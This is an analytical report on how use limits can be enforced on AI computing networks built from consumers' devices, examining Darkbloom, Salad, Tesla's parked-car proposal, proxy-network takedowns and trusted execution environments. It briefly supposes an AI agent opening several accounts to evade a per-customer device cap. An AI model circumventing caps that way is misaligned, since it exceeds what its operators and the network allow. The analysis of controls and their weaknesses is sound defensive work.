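# Enforcing limits on AI computing spread across users' devices: written policy, cryptography and independent review

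## AI networks built from other people's devices

A device network is a large group of privately owned machines, such as home computers and phones, that run AI jobs for other people using common software. Some proposals would add parked cars. Before today's AI industry existed, SETI@home and Folding@home borrowed volunteers' idle computers for scientific calculations. The newer networks sell the borrowed capacity to customers, whose jobs may contain source code, business plans or private conversations.

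Most of these jobs are inference, which means running a finished AI model to get an answer. Training, the process that produces the model, takes far more computing power and happens mostly in data centers.

A use limit restricts who may use such a network, what they may use it for, how much of it they may use, or who may see the work. Limits are much harder to enforce in a device network than in a data center, where one company controls the building, the machines and the staff, and can impose limits through all of them. Owners of devices in a network physically hold and administer their own machines, which the company that writes the rules has probably never seen.

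### From a request to an answer

Between customers and owners there is usually a coordinator, a service that admits devices, assigns jobs and in most cases writes the rules. A typical job goes like this:

1. The owner installs the network's software, which registers the device with the coordinator and lists the models it can run.
2. A customer's program sends a request, much as it would to any commercial AI service.
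3. The coordinator picks a free device that can run the chosen model and forwards the request to it.
4. The device runs the model and returns the answer.
5. The coordinator charges the customer and credits the owner.

Darkbloom's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* describes a service, now in public alpha, that runs AI models on other people's idle Macs. To use it, a developer changes one web address in existing code, and a coordinator matches each request to a Mac. The company says the request travels encrypted and that neither the coordinator nor the Mac's owner can read it.

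Far Labs, a startup in Abu Dhabi, splits one model across several machines and combines their partial outputs into a response, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. A single request then passes through machines in several strangers' homes, and one slow connection can delay the others, so this is harder than sending each device a whole, independent job.

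Requests can also travel between devices without passing through a coordinator. *Buzz*, a September 2026 post by the networking software maker Iroh, describes a workspace that the company Block is building for people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Members can offer their spare computing power to one another's agents. A relay server keeps the membership list and helps members find machines, but requests go directly from one member's machine to another's. This removes a central point where somebody could read everyone's work, but also the obvious place to count each member's use, so a cap on use would need some other mechanism.

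### Why idle machines attract AI firms

These networks are attractive mainly because device owners have already bought the hardware. Darkbloom says Apple has shipped over 100 million suitable machines since 2020, claims that they sit idle for an average of 18 hours a day, and prices selected models at about half of what it calls typical rates. Salad, a network based in Utah, rents out consumer GPUs (graphics cards, which also do most AI computation) from $0.02 an hour.

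Some buyers want a device's location more than its processor. Comben's *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* describes a service that the startup Phase launched in October 2026. It sends AI agents' web traffic through phone owners' home and mobile connections, because websites often block or slow automated traffic from data centers. Customers are paying to get around limits that website operators have set, and the websites' logs will show the phone owners' connections.

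Device owners earn little. Tom's Hardware calculates that an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, uses $40 to $50 of electricity a month if it runs around the clock at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Renting out a card at $0.02 an hour would bring in about $14 a month before the platform takes its cut, though that rate, the lowest, presumably applies to weaker cards. In 2021, when Salad's machines mined cryptocurrency, Tom's Hardware estimated that owners received about 14 cents of every dollar their machines earned. Acurast, a network of smartphones, pays phone owners from a pool of newly issued tokens instead of from customers' payments.

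Low pay makes expulsion a weak sanction, because an owner who makes a few dollars a month loses very little if the coordinator expels them.

### How large the networks are

Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, a figure that Tom's Hardware repeated in mid-2026. According to company figures reported by Comben, Acurast had more than 335,000 phones enrolled in autumn 2026, but only around 40,000, or about 12%, were fully active on an average day. Acurast's co-founder, Alessandro De Carli, says the active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers, which works out at about 17 phones per server. That comparison rests on a benchmark and will not hold for every job, because phones have little memory and can overheat, lose power or drop off the network. Darkbloom gives no count of connected Macs, and its figure of 100 million is the number of machines Apple has shipped.

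All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and companies looking for customers have reason to prefer large numbers. Even an accurate device count can give a false impression of how much useful work the devices do. Pearl is a blockchain whose promoters say it turns cryptocurrency mining into AI work. According to a preprint cited by Tom's Hardware, it ran the equivalent of 320,000 gaming GPUs on random arithmetic and produced no useful AI computation.

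### Tesla's parked cars

Tesla's proposal is far larger than any of these networks, and so far it is a projection. On an earnings call in April 2024 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, imagined a future fleet of 100 million Teslas running inference while parked. Stumpf (2024), in *Tesla Wants To Turn Cars Into 'Amazon Web Services' On Wheels*, gives his sum:

100 million cars × 1 kilowatt per car = 100 gigawatts

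The unit measures the electricity the computers draw, so it is only a rough guide to how much they could compute. Musk reasoned, like Darkbloom, that buyers of the cars have already paid for the hardware and that it is idle most of the time. He repeated the projection on the third-quarter 2025 call. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer* noted that owners would worry about the extra electricity and the heat stress on their cars' computers, and would probably want a clear benefit in return.

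Both numbers in the calculation are far above present values. Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars in its history by October 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Stumpf cites an estimate of 100 watts for the car computer known as Hardware 4 or AI4. Ten million cars at 100 watts would make 1 gigawatt, a hundredth of the projection, and even that is generous because it includes scrapped cars and cars with older computers. In 2024 Musk expected later generations of hardware to supply the full kilowatt. But on 22 November 2026 he wrote that cars will stay on AI4 and that the next chip, AI5, will go to Tesla's humanoid robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026).

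In March 2026 the idea had seemed close to becoming a product. Musk announced that Digital Optimus, a joint project of Tesla and his AI company xAI, worked in every car with an AI4 computer. The software operates a computer screen as an office worker would. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars* quotes his promise that "your car can do office work for you when not driving" and a statement that Tesla was deploying millions of dedicated units at its Supercharger charging stations. A car that works only for its owner is not yet part of a device network, since it runs no one else's jobs. Two further claims come from the blog of Basenor, a car accessories seller and a weak source. *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* gave a launch date about six months away, and *Tesla Vehicles to Become Mobile Compute Nodes* attributes the wider plan to a post by Tesla itself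 on 13 March.

Six months from then was September. On the second-quarter earnings call, Tesla (2026) was still designing the Supercharger units, large boxes of computers called Megapod. These would be Tesla's machines on Tesla's sites, so they would amount to small data centers. The company's third-quarter highlights, which ETV Bharat's *Tesla ਨੇ ਰੋਬੋਟ ਦਾ ਉਤਪਾਦਨ ਕੀਤਾ ਸ਼ੁਰੂ* (2026) quotes in English, cover robotaxis, robots, batteries and training computers, but not computing in parked cars. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that at the shareholder meeting in early December, Musk talked about owners perhaps adding their cars to a robotaxi fleet one day, which is a different business. There is no good evidence that any customer had run a job on a stranger's parked Tesla by then.

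### Whom a limit binds

Existing networks already set limits on access, resources, privacy and purpose. Buzz lets only members use the shared machines. Far Labs and Evolving Edge, a similar startup in Austin, cap how much of an owner's processor, memory, storage and network connection a job may take. Darkbloom uses encryption to limit who may see the work. Limits on purpose, such as a ban on writing malicious software, are the most difficult kind because somebody has to judge what a job is for.

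Any such limit is aimed at somebody. At least six parties can affect what happens on a device network, and each has different powers.

| Party | What its position allows | A limit aimed at it | Who remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Inspect, alter or switch off the device | Owners may not look at jobs | A coordinator that copies requests before forwarding them |
| Coordinator | Admit devices, assign jobs, keep the accounts, change the rules | The coordinator may keep no copies | The owner of the device that runs the job |
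| Customer | Choose the model, the request and the number of devices | Customers may not produce malicious software | A thief with a customer's password |
| Software signer | Approve the updates that devices install | Two people must approve each release | An owner who runs an altered copy |
| Outside attacker | Steal passwords or keys, exploit software flaws | Access controls and criminal law | Insiders, who have no need to break in |
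| AI agent acting as customer | Send requests without a person watching, possibly from many accounts | A person must approve an agent's large jobs | A human customer who submits the same jobs by hand |

Far Labs and Evolving Edge run each customer's job in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps the job away from the device owner's files. The sandbox does not stop the owner from examining the job, because the owner controls the machine it runs on. Darkbloom has concentrated on protecting customers' jobs from device owners.

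One party can also hold several roles. Darkbloom's software for Mac owners updates itself, so whoever approves the updates can change how every connected Mac behaves. In Musk's proposal, Tesla would presumably be coordinator, software signer and manufacturer. A car owner would also have much less control over the car's computer than the owner of a gaming PC has over theirs. An owner may also be a customer, and could try to steer jobs toward their own machine to collect the payment.

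Rules written for people are hard to apply to AI agents. An agent cannot sign a contract, so a written limit applies to it only through its operator, who may not know what the agent is doing at a given moment. Buzz admits both people and agents to its communities, and membership gives both access to the shared machines.

### Hashes, signatures and public-key encryption

Technical limits on a device network rely on a small set of cryptographic tools.

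A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and the same input always gives the same result. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a list of hashes can identify exact versions of programs or models. A hash does not show whether a program is good or harmful.

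A digital signature shows who approved a piece of data. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the exact message. In Buzz, members' machines publish signed notices to announce that they are available. The check establishes that someone used the private key, but not that this person was its rightful holder or that the message is true.

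Public-key encryption also uses a pair of keys, to keep messages secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. (In practice, the software usually encrypts the message with a fresh one-time key and uses the recipient's public key to protect that key.) A coordinator can therefore pass on a request that it cannot read, provided the customer has the right public key. If the customer gets that key from the coordinator, a dishonest coordinator could supply its own, read the request and encrypt it again for the device. Customers need an independent way to tie a key to a particular device and its software. Providing this is one purpose of remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

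This kind of encryption protects a request in transit. The device has to decrypt the request before running an ordinary model on it, and the owner has physical access to the device.

### The example network

Consider an invented network of 50,000 home computers. One company runs the coordinator and pays owners for the time their machines spend on jobs. Its software team signs each release, and the standard software installs only updates with a valid signature. Customers include businesses, private individuals and AI agents acting for either. The company has announced three rules:

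- Rule A: only the customer can read a request.
- Rule B: only models on an approved list may run.
- Rule C: no customer may use more than 1,000 devices at once unless two of three named reviewers approve.

Rule A has to hold against nearly everyone except the customer. Even if the company asks every device owner to promise not to look at jobs, and they all keep the promise, the company's staff could still read requests on the coordinator's servers. If customers encrypt their requests so that only the device can decrypt them, the staff cannot read them, and Rule A again depends on the owners' promise.

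For Rule B, the approved list contains the hash of each permitted model file. The software rejects customer requests for models that aren't on the list. However, an owner could, for example, alter the software to skip the check and load a different file. Anyone who can edit the list can also get a dangerous model approved without breaking the rule.

Rule C caps each customer at 2% of the network, or 1,000 of its 50,000 computers, but the coordinator counts them by account. A customer with three accounts could run 900 computers on each, 2,700 at once, without exceeding the limit on any account and without any reviewer knowing. An AI agent might open those accounts faster than a person could. The company itself is not a customer, so on a literal reading it could use all 50,000 computers for its own project without asking the reviewers.

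## What written rules can and cannot enforce

Suppose the company behind the example network puts Rule A in its terms of service and does nothing else. Each of the 50,000 owners ticks a box promising not to look at customers' requests, but nothing stops an owner from looking anyway. If one does, the job still runs normally, the customer gets an answer and the coordinator pays the owner.

Policy-only enforcement backs a limit with terms, contracts, promises or law, but nothing technical stops a breach. It is cheap and quick to set up. Darkbloom, a network of idle Macs, argues that a "marketplace promise is not enough" when somebody else owns the hardware, though it sells a technical alternative and so has an interest in criticizing policy.

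### The argument that policy alone is weak

The argument has four premises:

1. Breaches on private devices are hard to see.
2. People who are anonymous, or who live in another country, are hard to punish.
3. Whoever wrote the rule can change it or waive it.
4. A breach may earn more than the punishment costs.

An inequality shows how they fit together. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance that somebody detects it, q the chance that punishment follows detection, and S the cost of that punishment to the offender. A person who cares only about money, and who keeps the gain either way, will obey the rule when

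p × q × S > G

Poor visibility lowers p. Anonymity lowers q, and so does an author who tends to waive the rule. The premise about earnings concerns how large S is relative to G. Because the left side is a product, one factor close to zero makes the whole product small, so even a million-dollar penalty does not deter an owner who is sure that nobody will notice.

Most people do not calculate like this. Many owners would keep a promise about strangers' messages out of decency, or because the messages don't interest them. But a limit has to hold against the minority the inequality describes, and on a network of 50,000 devices, even 0.1% of owners is 50 people.

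### Seeing a breach

How easily a breach can be detected depends on where it happens. A customer who uses three accounts to get around Rule C leaves billing records on the coordinator's servers that somebody could compare. An owner who copies a request from their own computer's memory may leave no record outside the house.

The company could inspect devices. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 run altered software that skips Rule B's check for approved models. The company picks 500 devices at random, and an inspection always reveals the alteration. The chance that all 500 turn out to be clean is

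(49,950 ÷ 50,000) × (49,949 ÷ 49,999) × … × (49,451 ÷ 49,501) ≈ 0.605

with one fraction for each device picked. The chance of finding at least one altered device is therefore about 39.5%. To raise it to 95%, the company would have to inspect about 2,900 devices, nearly 6% of the network.

Repeated inspections are better at showing a company that some devices have been altered than at deterring owners from altering them. If the company inspects a new random sample of 500 devices every month, and the same 50 devices stay altered, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them within a year. Any particular owner faces only a 1% chance of inspection each month, or about 11% over the year. Deterrence depends on this individual risk, so the inspections may deter very few owners.

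These figures are optimistic because they assume that inspections always recognize an altered device. Visiting 500 homes is impractical, so the company would in practice ask the software on each device to report on itself, and altered software can return the expected answer. If inspections recognized an altered device only half the time, the chance of finding one in a round would fall to about 22%. Remote attestation is meant to produce a report that the owner cannot fake.

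Owners often cannot see what other people do with their machines. Hola, a free service that lets people get around location blocks on websites, claimed more than 9.7 million users in 2015. It worked by sending each user's traffic through other users' idle devices. Hola also sold businesses access to those devices under the brand name Luminati. The Register's *'Free' VPN Hola is LITERALLY flogging access to users' devices* (2015) reported that many users did not realize their machines carried the traffic. Hola's FAQ had described the service vaguely as "sharing the idle resources of its users for the benefit of all". Frederick Brennan, founder of the message board 8chan, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2015) that users of the free service could not opt out.

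Brennan had reason to investigate because a spammer known as Bui had used Luminati to flood 8chan with posts between 23 and 25 May 2015. Thousands arrived within 30 seconds, about 100 times the site's peak traffic, and crashed its servers. The posts came from ordinary home and university connections, so 8chan's filters did not detect the attack. According to Brennan, the attacker said he had simply signed up for a free trial. Hola's founder, Ofer Vilenski, confirmed the attack to The Register and said that the company screened its business customers but that this one had got through.

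Hola limited what customers could use its network for and checked new customers, but it was the victim who made the breach public. Luminati's customers could hide behind people who had no idea they were providing cover. Device owners in an AI network are in a similar position if they cannot read the jobs they run. Encryption that protects customers from owners also stops owners from noticing that a job is malicious.

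Violations are much easier to detect inside a large, identifiable company under a regulator. A secret project on 50,000 computers would need engineers, invoices and managers' approval, and any of the people involved could report it. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have to rely on random inspections. Even so, employers miss a good deal of what happens on machines they control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using banned public AI tools. Because that figure combines suspicion with evidence, it doesn't show how many of these employers could have proved a breach. It also doesn't show how common breaches were within each organization, since one disobedient employee was enough for an organization to be counted.

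### Finding somebody to punish

IPIDEA was a residential proxy network, a service that lets paying customers send internet traffic through other people's home connections. Google announced its action against the network on 28 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026).

According to The Hacker News (2026), IPIDEA got its code onto people's devices in several ways. It paid app developers for each download of an app containing its software, which then routed strangers' traffic through the user's device. Streaming boxes from obscure brands came with proxy software preinstalled. Other people joined knowingly because IPIDEA offered "easy cash" for unused bandwidth. Uren wrote in *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (2026) that most owners of devices in such networks don't know their devices are being used this way.

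An IPIDEA spokesperson admitted to "relatively aggressive market expansion strategies" but told The Wall Street Journal that the company had "explicitly opposed any form of illegal or abusive conduct". Despite that opposition, Google observed more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA in a single week that January, including spies and criminals from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

Punishing the people responsible was difficult. The same operators ran at least 13 proxy brands, and Google complained of "intentionally murky ownership structures" and of reseller agreements that made enforcement hard. In July 2025 it had sued 25 unnamed people or entities in China as the alleged operators of BadBox 2.0, a related network of hijacked devices. Without their names, Google will probably have trouble collecting damages.

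Google instead obtained court orders against the web domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and advertise, and it set Android's built-in protection to remove apps containing the code. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report that these measures would disconnect more than nine million Android devices from the network. So a foreign operator that relies on companies that obey the court can suffer serious losses even if no court ever gets hold of the people behind it.

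However, CyberScoop reported that part of IPIDEA's infrastructure survived the takedown. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reported that operators who lose their devices buy capacity from competitors and carry on as resellers. Court action is also slow. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on such takedowns for the Center for Strategic & International Studies, told Uren that "while criminals move in seconds, the legal process can take months".

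The July post announced a second action, against NetNut, a proxy network with at least 2 million devices. Google had counted 316 threat groups using it in one week of June. The premise that offenders are anonymous or out of reach is harder to apply to NetNut, because its owner was listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, according to Clubic's *Google s'attaque à un vaste réseau de proxies résidentiels lié à NetNut* (2026). American authorities could act directly, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a seizure notice from the FBI and Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators had replaced NetNut's homepage.

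Having a known owner made NetNut easier to act against, but a stock market listing had not prevented the abuse. Listing rules require a company to tell investors about its business, but they don't require a regulator to examine what customers do with its network.

Whether a written rule can be enforced depends mostly on whether the offender has something valuable that an authority can take. Uren recalls that Elon Musk's social network X defied a court order in Brazil, and that Musk gave in only after a judge blocked X nationwide and froze the financial assets of Starlink, his satellite internet service. A court could likewise target the bank accounts, offices and customers of a large AI company that runs a device network, but a student who joins the same network under a false name has, at most, a computer and a few dollars of unpaid earnings to lose.

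Coordinators can narrow this gap by checking who their customers are. Vilenski argued that Hola was a poor tool for serious criminals because, unlike the anonymity network Tor, it could trace a request to a customer and help the police. The Register pointed out that Luminati also advertised "Real anonymity", which weakens his argument. Hola's known sanction against Bui was to close his account, which would do little to deter an attacker using a free trial.

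### Rules that their author can change

Nvidia's license for its GeForce software shows how much control the author of a written rule keeps. GeForce cards are graphics cards for gamers, and many computers in device networks have one. The cards work at full capacity only with Nvidia's driver, the software that connects them to the rest of the computer.

A copy of Nvidia's software license from 31 December 2017 did not restrict use in data centers. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reported that the company added a restriction within days. The license Nvidia publishes still bars customers from using the software in a data center, except for blockchain processing.

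Nvidia said that gaming cards were never designed for crowded server racks running around the clock. Buyers could suspect that it also wanted to sell them more expensive cards. A GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card, cost $699, while Nvidia's V100 card for data centers cost over $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at double-precision arithmetic, which some scientific work needs, but a technician at a medical research facility told The Register that much of the facility's work did not need it. The new restriction did not change the cards themselves, but it threatened to make computing far more expensive for such buyers.

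The license does not define "datacenter". When asked for a definition, an Nvidia spokesperson said there were "many different types" and that the word typically meant larger installations that give many users constant access. The spokesperson also said the company did not intend to prohibit researchers' non-commercial uses below datacenter scale, and that it would discuss unlicensed uses case by case.

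Researchers can't safely rely on this approach, though it may well be a sensible way to run a license. Only a document signed by an authorized Nvidia officer can change the license's terms. A friendly statement to a reporter doesn't change them, so a laboratory that relies on one depends on Nvidia's continued goodwill.

Enforcement appears to have been patchy. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud startup pointed out that LeaderGPU openly rented out GeForce cards and said that it belonged to Nvidia's program for startups. The reply confirmed that using the cards in data centers violated the license but did not explain LeaderGPU's position. LeaderGPU may have had private permission; otherwise, Nvidia was tolerating a breach that anyone could find with a web search.

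Another clause forbids customers to "provide commercial hosting services with the SOFTWARE". Read literally, it might also cover someone who rents out the GeForce card in a gaming PC through a network such as Salad. The startup founder asked about both consumers and data centers, but the reply addressed only data centers. An owner could therefore break the rule regularly without Nvidia, the coordinator or the owner considering whether it applies.

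Companies can change their written rules quickly when it suits them. After the attack on 8chan, Hola rewrote its explanation of the service within about a day to tell users that other people's traffic would pass through their idle devices. The new explanation was an improvement, but people who had installed the software under the old one were already part of the network, and Hola alone had decided what to tell them and when.

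A rule's author has much less freedom to change it when someone else must agree. A large customer can negotiate a contract that the coordinator may not alter without the customer's signature. A regulator can make a limit a condition of a company's permission to operate, so that the company cannot waive it. In the example network, if Rule C exists only in the company's terms of service, the company could delete it tomorrow or replace all three reviewers with its own managers. If Rule C were also in contracts with several hundred business customers, deleting it would expose the company to a claim from each of them. Outside audits could at least reveal a change that the company had kept quiet.

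Waivers can be reasonable, since a rule without exceptions would have shut out the university laboratories that Nvidia said it did not want to stop. But the person who decides whether to grant a waiver often profits when it is granted.

### When a breach pays

Imagine that a competitor of one customer offers an owner in the example network $1,000 for copies of that customer's requests. The only sanction for breaking Rule A is exclusion from the network, which would cost the owner $400 in future income. Even if the company is certain to detect the breach and to exclude the owner, the owner still comes out ahead:

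$1,000 − $400 = $600

More inspections cannot help, because p and q are already 100%. The $400 figure is also a generous estimate of the owner's loss. At Salad's lowest rate, which would bring in $14 a month, earning $400 would take more than two years, even before subtracting electricity and the platform's cut. An owner who can rejoin under another name loses even less.

The penalty needed to outweigh the $1,000 rises quickly as punishment becomes less likely:

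| Chance that the owner is punished | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $1,000 |
| 50% | More than $2,000 |
| 10% | More than $10,000 |
| 1% | More than $100,000 |

One round of 500 inspections gives each owner a 1% chance of being inspected, which puts the owner in the bottom row. Even an inspection might find nothing in this case, because a copied request need not leave any trace in the software.

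If an owner who is caught must also give up the gain, a breach earns $1,000 when it goes unnoticed and loses $400 when it is punished, so it stops being profitable on average once the chance of punishment exceeds about 71% (1,000 ÷ 1,400). A coordinator can take back gains from money that it handles itself by holding owners' pay for a few weeks, but it cannot use this method to take back a payment from the customer's competitor.

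Legal damages have a larger effect. If the contract made the owner liable for $50,000 on top of exclusion, a chance of punishment of just under 2% would be enough. That assumes a court would enforce the full sum and the owner could pay it. Many owners could not, and suing gaming enthusiasts for that much might soon make it hard for a company to recruit others.

Criminal penalties do not always deter people when the potential gain is large. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, but Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Department of Justice had dismantled the network by December 2025. This case doesn't show how many others the law deterred, because people who decide against smuggling do not appear in court records.

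A big company usually has more to lose than to gain by breaking the rules. A business customer whose access to the network is worth $2 million a year would be foolish to risk it for $1,000, and a fine or a damaged reputation would add to the loss. But the gain from breaking the rules can also grow with the size of the company. If unrestricted use of all 50,000 computers would give a firm a valuable lead over its rivals, it may regard a fine of a few million dollars as a cost of doing business.

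### What a written rule can do that software cannot

Written rules can cover things that are very hard to express in code, so supporters of policy still have a good case even if they concede most of these objections.

The clearest example is a customer's purpose. Suppose two customers each send the network the same program and ask a model to find its security flaws. One wrote the program and wants to fix it, while the other intends to break into the computers that run it. Their requests could be identical, so no hash, signature or filter applied to the request alone can tell them apart. The company can write a rule that customers may test only software they own or have permission to test, and ask for proof. Nvidia's exception for blockchain similarly separates two uses of the same card and driver by what the customer is trying to achieve.

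Written rules also adapt to cases that nobody foresaw. One added sentence would prohibit, on paper, using several accounts to get round Rule C: "Accounts under the same person's control count as one customer." This covers accounts opened by an AI agent, an assistant or a company set up for the purpose, even though it doesn't list them. A limit built into the devices could refuse a 1,001st computer, but somebody would still have to decide which accounts the same person controls.

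Suppose 50 of 50,000 devices have been altered, and the company's inspection wrongly flags 1% of honest devices. A round of 500 inspections would flag about 5 innocent owners but include an average of only 0.5 altered devices. The company would therefore falsely accuse about ten owners for each one who had altered the software. A written procedure can require the company to hear the owners it accuses before excluding them, while an automatic lockout with no appeal would exclude them without a hearing.

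Written rules can also create legal liability. If encryption fails and a customer's business plans leak, a contract or statute can entitle the customer to compensation. Gomes argues that liability gives firms economic reasons to behave well that technical safeguards do not create on their own. His examples include the European Union's revised product liability law, under which he says companies that deploy modified AI models can be liable in the same way as producers. He accepts that liability does little about people who misuse AI without a commercial motive.

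Written terms can also authorize technical measures. When Google acted against NetNut, it disabled Google accounts that the network used to control hijacked devices, citing violations of its terms of service. The terms gave Google a published reason to close the accounts without waiting for a court, although they had not stopped NetNut from opening them.

How well these protections work depends on who drafts them. Under the Nvidia license, a customer with a complaint must first try to settle it informally for up to 60 days and then usually go to binding arbitration, without a jury or a class action. Customers can opt out of arbitration by writing to Nvidia within 30 days of first using the software. Where the law permits, the license caps Nvidia's total liability at what the customer paid for the software, or $10 if the customer paid nothing. The customer has a way to appeal and a party to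 hold liable, but few people who paid nothing would go through arbitration in California to recover at most $10.

Limits on purpose also depend the most on what customers disclose. The burglar in the example can claim to own the program and forge proof of ownership. A false statement gives the company grounds to expel the customer and perhaps sue, but these penalties hardly matter to someone using a stolen credit card, though they do matter to a customer with a known identity and a reputation to protect.

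In the example network, policy could enforce Rule C fairly well against business customers, because they have signed contracts, their use appears in the coordinator's records, and they have much more than $400 to lose. Against the company itself, Rule C needs a contract or a law that the company cannot rewrite. Rule A is the hardest to enforce through policy, because an owner can read a request without leaving a record, may live anywhere, and risks only a small income. An owner's promise not to read requests therefore protects customers only from owners who would not have read them anyway.

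## Keeping a device's owner away from the work it runs

Companies that sell private computing on other people's machines describe it as "encrypted", "isolated" or "secure". These words can refer to three different protections, and only one is meant to stop the device's owner from reading a customer's request.

Encryption in transit protects a message from eavesdroppers on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, but not from whoever controls the machine that decrypts it.

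A sandbox, which Far Labs and Evolving Edge already use, protects the owner from the job. Docker, which makes sandboxing tools, describes in *Isolation layers* five barriers that "protect your host", meaning the computer that runs the job.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the job from the device's owner. It is an area the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, so even an administrator cannot look inside.

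| Protection | Whom it stops | Who can still read the request |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Anyone on the network between the two machines | Whoever controls either machine |
| Sandbox | A customer whose job attacks the owner's device | The device's owner |
| TEE | The owner, and any software the owner installs | The software inside the TEE, and anyone it sends data to |

Besides inference, Darkbloom lets Mac owners host automated software tests for customers. Each test runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which shares no folders with the Mac and reaches the internet only through Darkbloom's gateway. This keeps the test away from the owner's photos and passwords. Inference requests instead need to be protected from the owner, and Darkbloom runs them differently.

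### What makes a TEE different from ordinary software protection

In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic list three properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operating system cannot read the TEE's memory. Debugging features, which programmers normally use to pause a program and examine it, do not work inside the TEE. The hardware also supports remote attestation, which lets a customer check which software is running there before sending anything.

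The hardware has to provide the isolation because the owner controls the software. If a program shields a job from other programs, an administrator can install software that disables that program. In a TEE, the processor enforces the barrier and typically encrypts the protected memory with a key that the operating system never receives, so an owner who copies that memory gets unreadable data.

To use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a customer encrypts a request with a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. Software there decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves. The coordinator and the device's owner handle only encrypted data.

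The same arrangement can also hide the model from the device's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a separate aim, because a company may want to run its model on hardware it does not trust. Without this protection, a device network can safely use only models whose developers don't mind strangers copying them.

### One request through Darkbloom

Darkbloom's Macs do not run inference in a TEE. According to Darkbloom's current documentation, a request takes this route:

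1. The customer's program sends the request to the coordinator over an ordinary encrypted web connection. The customer can also "seal" the request with the coordinator's public key, but this is optional.
2. The coordinator decrypts the request in memory. It checks it, picks a Mac and reserves money from the customer's balance.
3. The coordinator encrypts the request again, this time with the public key of the chosen Mac's provider process, which is the Darkbloom program running there. It never picks a Mac that has not registered such a key.
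4. The provider process decrypts the request and runs the model on the Mac's graphics processor.
5. The process encrypts the answer and returns it to the coordinator, which passes it on to the customer. If part of the answer arrives unencrypted or under the wrong key, the coordinator marks the Mac as untrusted and the request fails.

So the request is readable text in the Mac's memory during step 4. Four measures are supposed to keep the owner from reading it there.

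The provider process has macOS block debuggers, which could otherwise attach to the process and display the customer's words. Apple's Hardened Runtime, a set of restrictions that developers can turn on for their programs, prevents other software from reading the process's memory or inserting code into it. The process also disables core dumps, which are files that an operating system may write when a program crashes and that can contain everything in the program's memory.

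All of this depends on System Integrity Protection (SIP), the macOS feature that stops even an administrator from altering protected parts of the system. With SIP off, an administrator can read a running process's memory. An owner can turn SIP off only by restarting the Mac, and Darkbloom's July 2026 documentation relies on that restart to protect requests. Restarting ends the provider process and clears the request it was handling from memory. After the restart, the genuine provider software refuses to serve requests while SIP is off.

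This is a good argument that an owner can't start snooping in the middle of a job. It is weaker for an owner who prepares in advance, because it assumes that the Mac is running Darkbloom's genuine software on a genuine copy of macOS. Darkbloom checks this with remote attestation.

Apple's Secure Enclave is a security processor inside Apple's chips, isolated from the main processor and the operating system. In the design that Darkbloom described in July, it had the limited role of creating and holding a private key that identified the Mac, and using that key to sign statements about the machine. The model never ran there. A different key decrypts requests, and the provider process holds it. Darkbloom's home page attributes decryption to a "hardware-bound key", but that description fits the Mac's signing key much better.

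Inference therefore runs in an ordinary macOS process with extra restrictions. The operating system protects that process, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to remain secure even if an attacker controls the operating system.

In July the company claimed that the only remaining attack was to physically probe the memory chips, and that Apple accepts the same risk in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too large for an iPhone. But Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes custom-built hardware and a hardened operating system designed for privacy, whereas Darkbloom uses consumer Macs owned by the people it is meant to keep out. By November 2026 the company had conceded in Darkbloom's documentation that the protections do not make the owner "cryptographically unable to read the process".

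### Whether Darkbloom's coordinator can read requests

Darkbloom has given conflicting accounts of its coordinator. In September 2026 its home page said that the coordinator "routes traffic it cannot read". But its July documentation said that the coordinator re-encrypts each request for the chosen Mac inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts.

The coordinator can read the requests, so the home page's promise was wrong. It must decrypt a request before encrypting the contents for a different recipient, and the current documentation confirms that it does. Darkbloom now tells Mac owners, "Do not describe this as end-to-end encryption." Eigen Labs, which develops Darkbloom, calls the coordinator "part of the trusted routing layer" in EigenCloud's *Project Darkbloom*.

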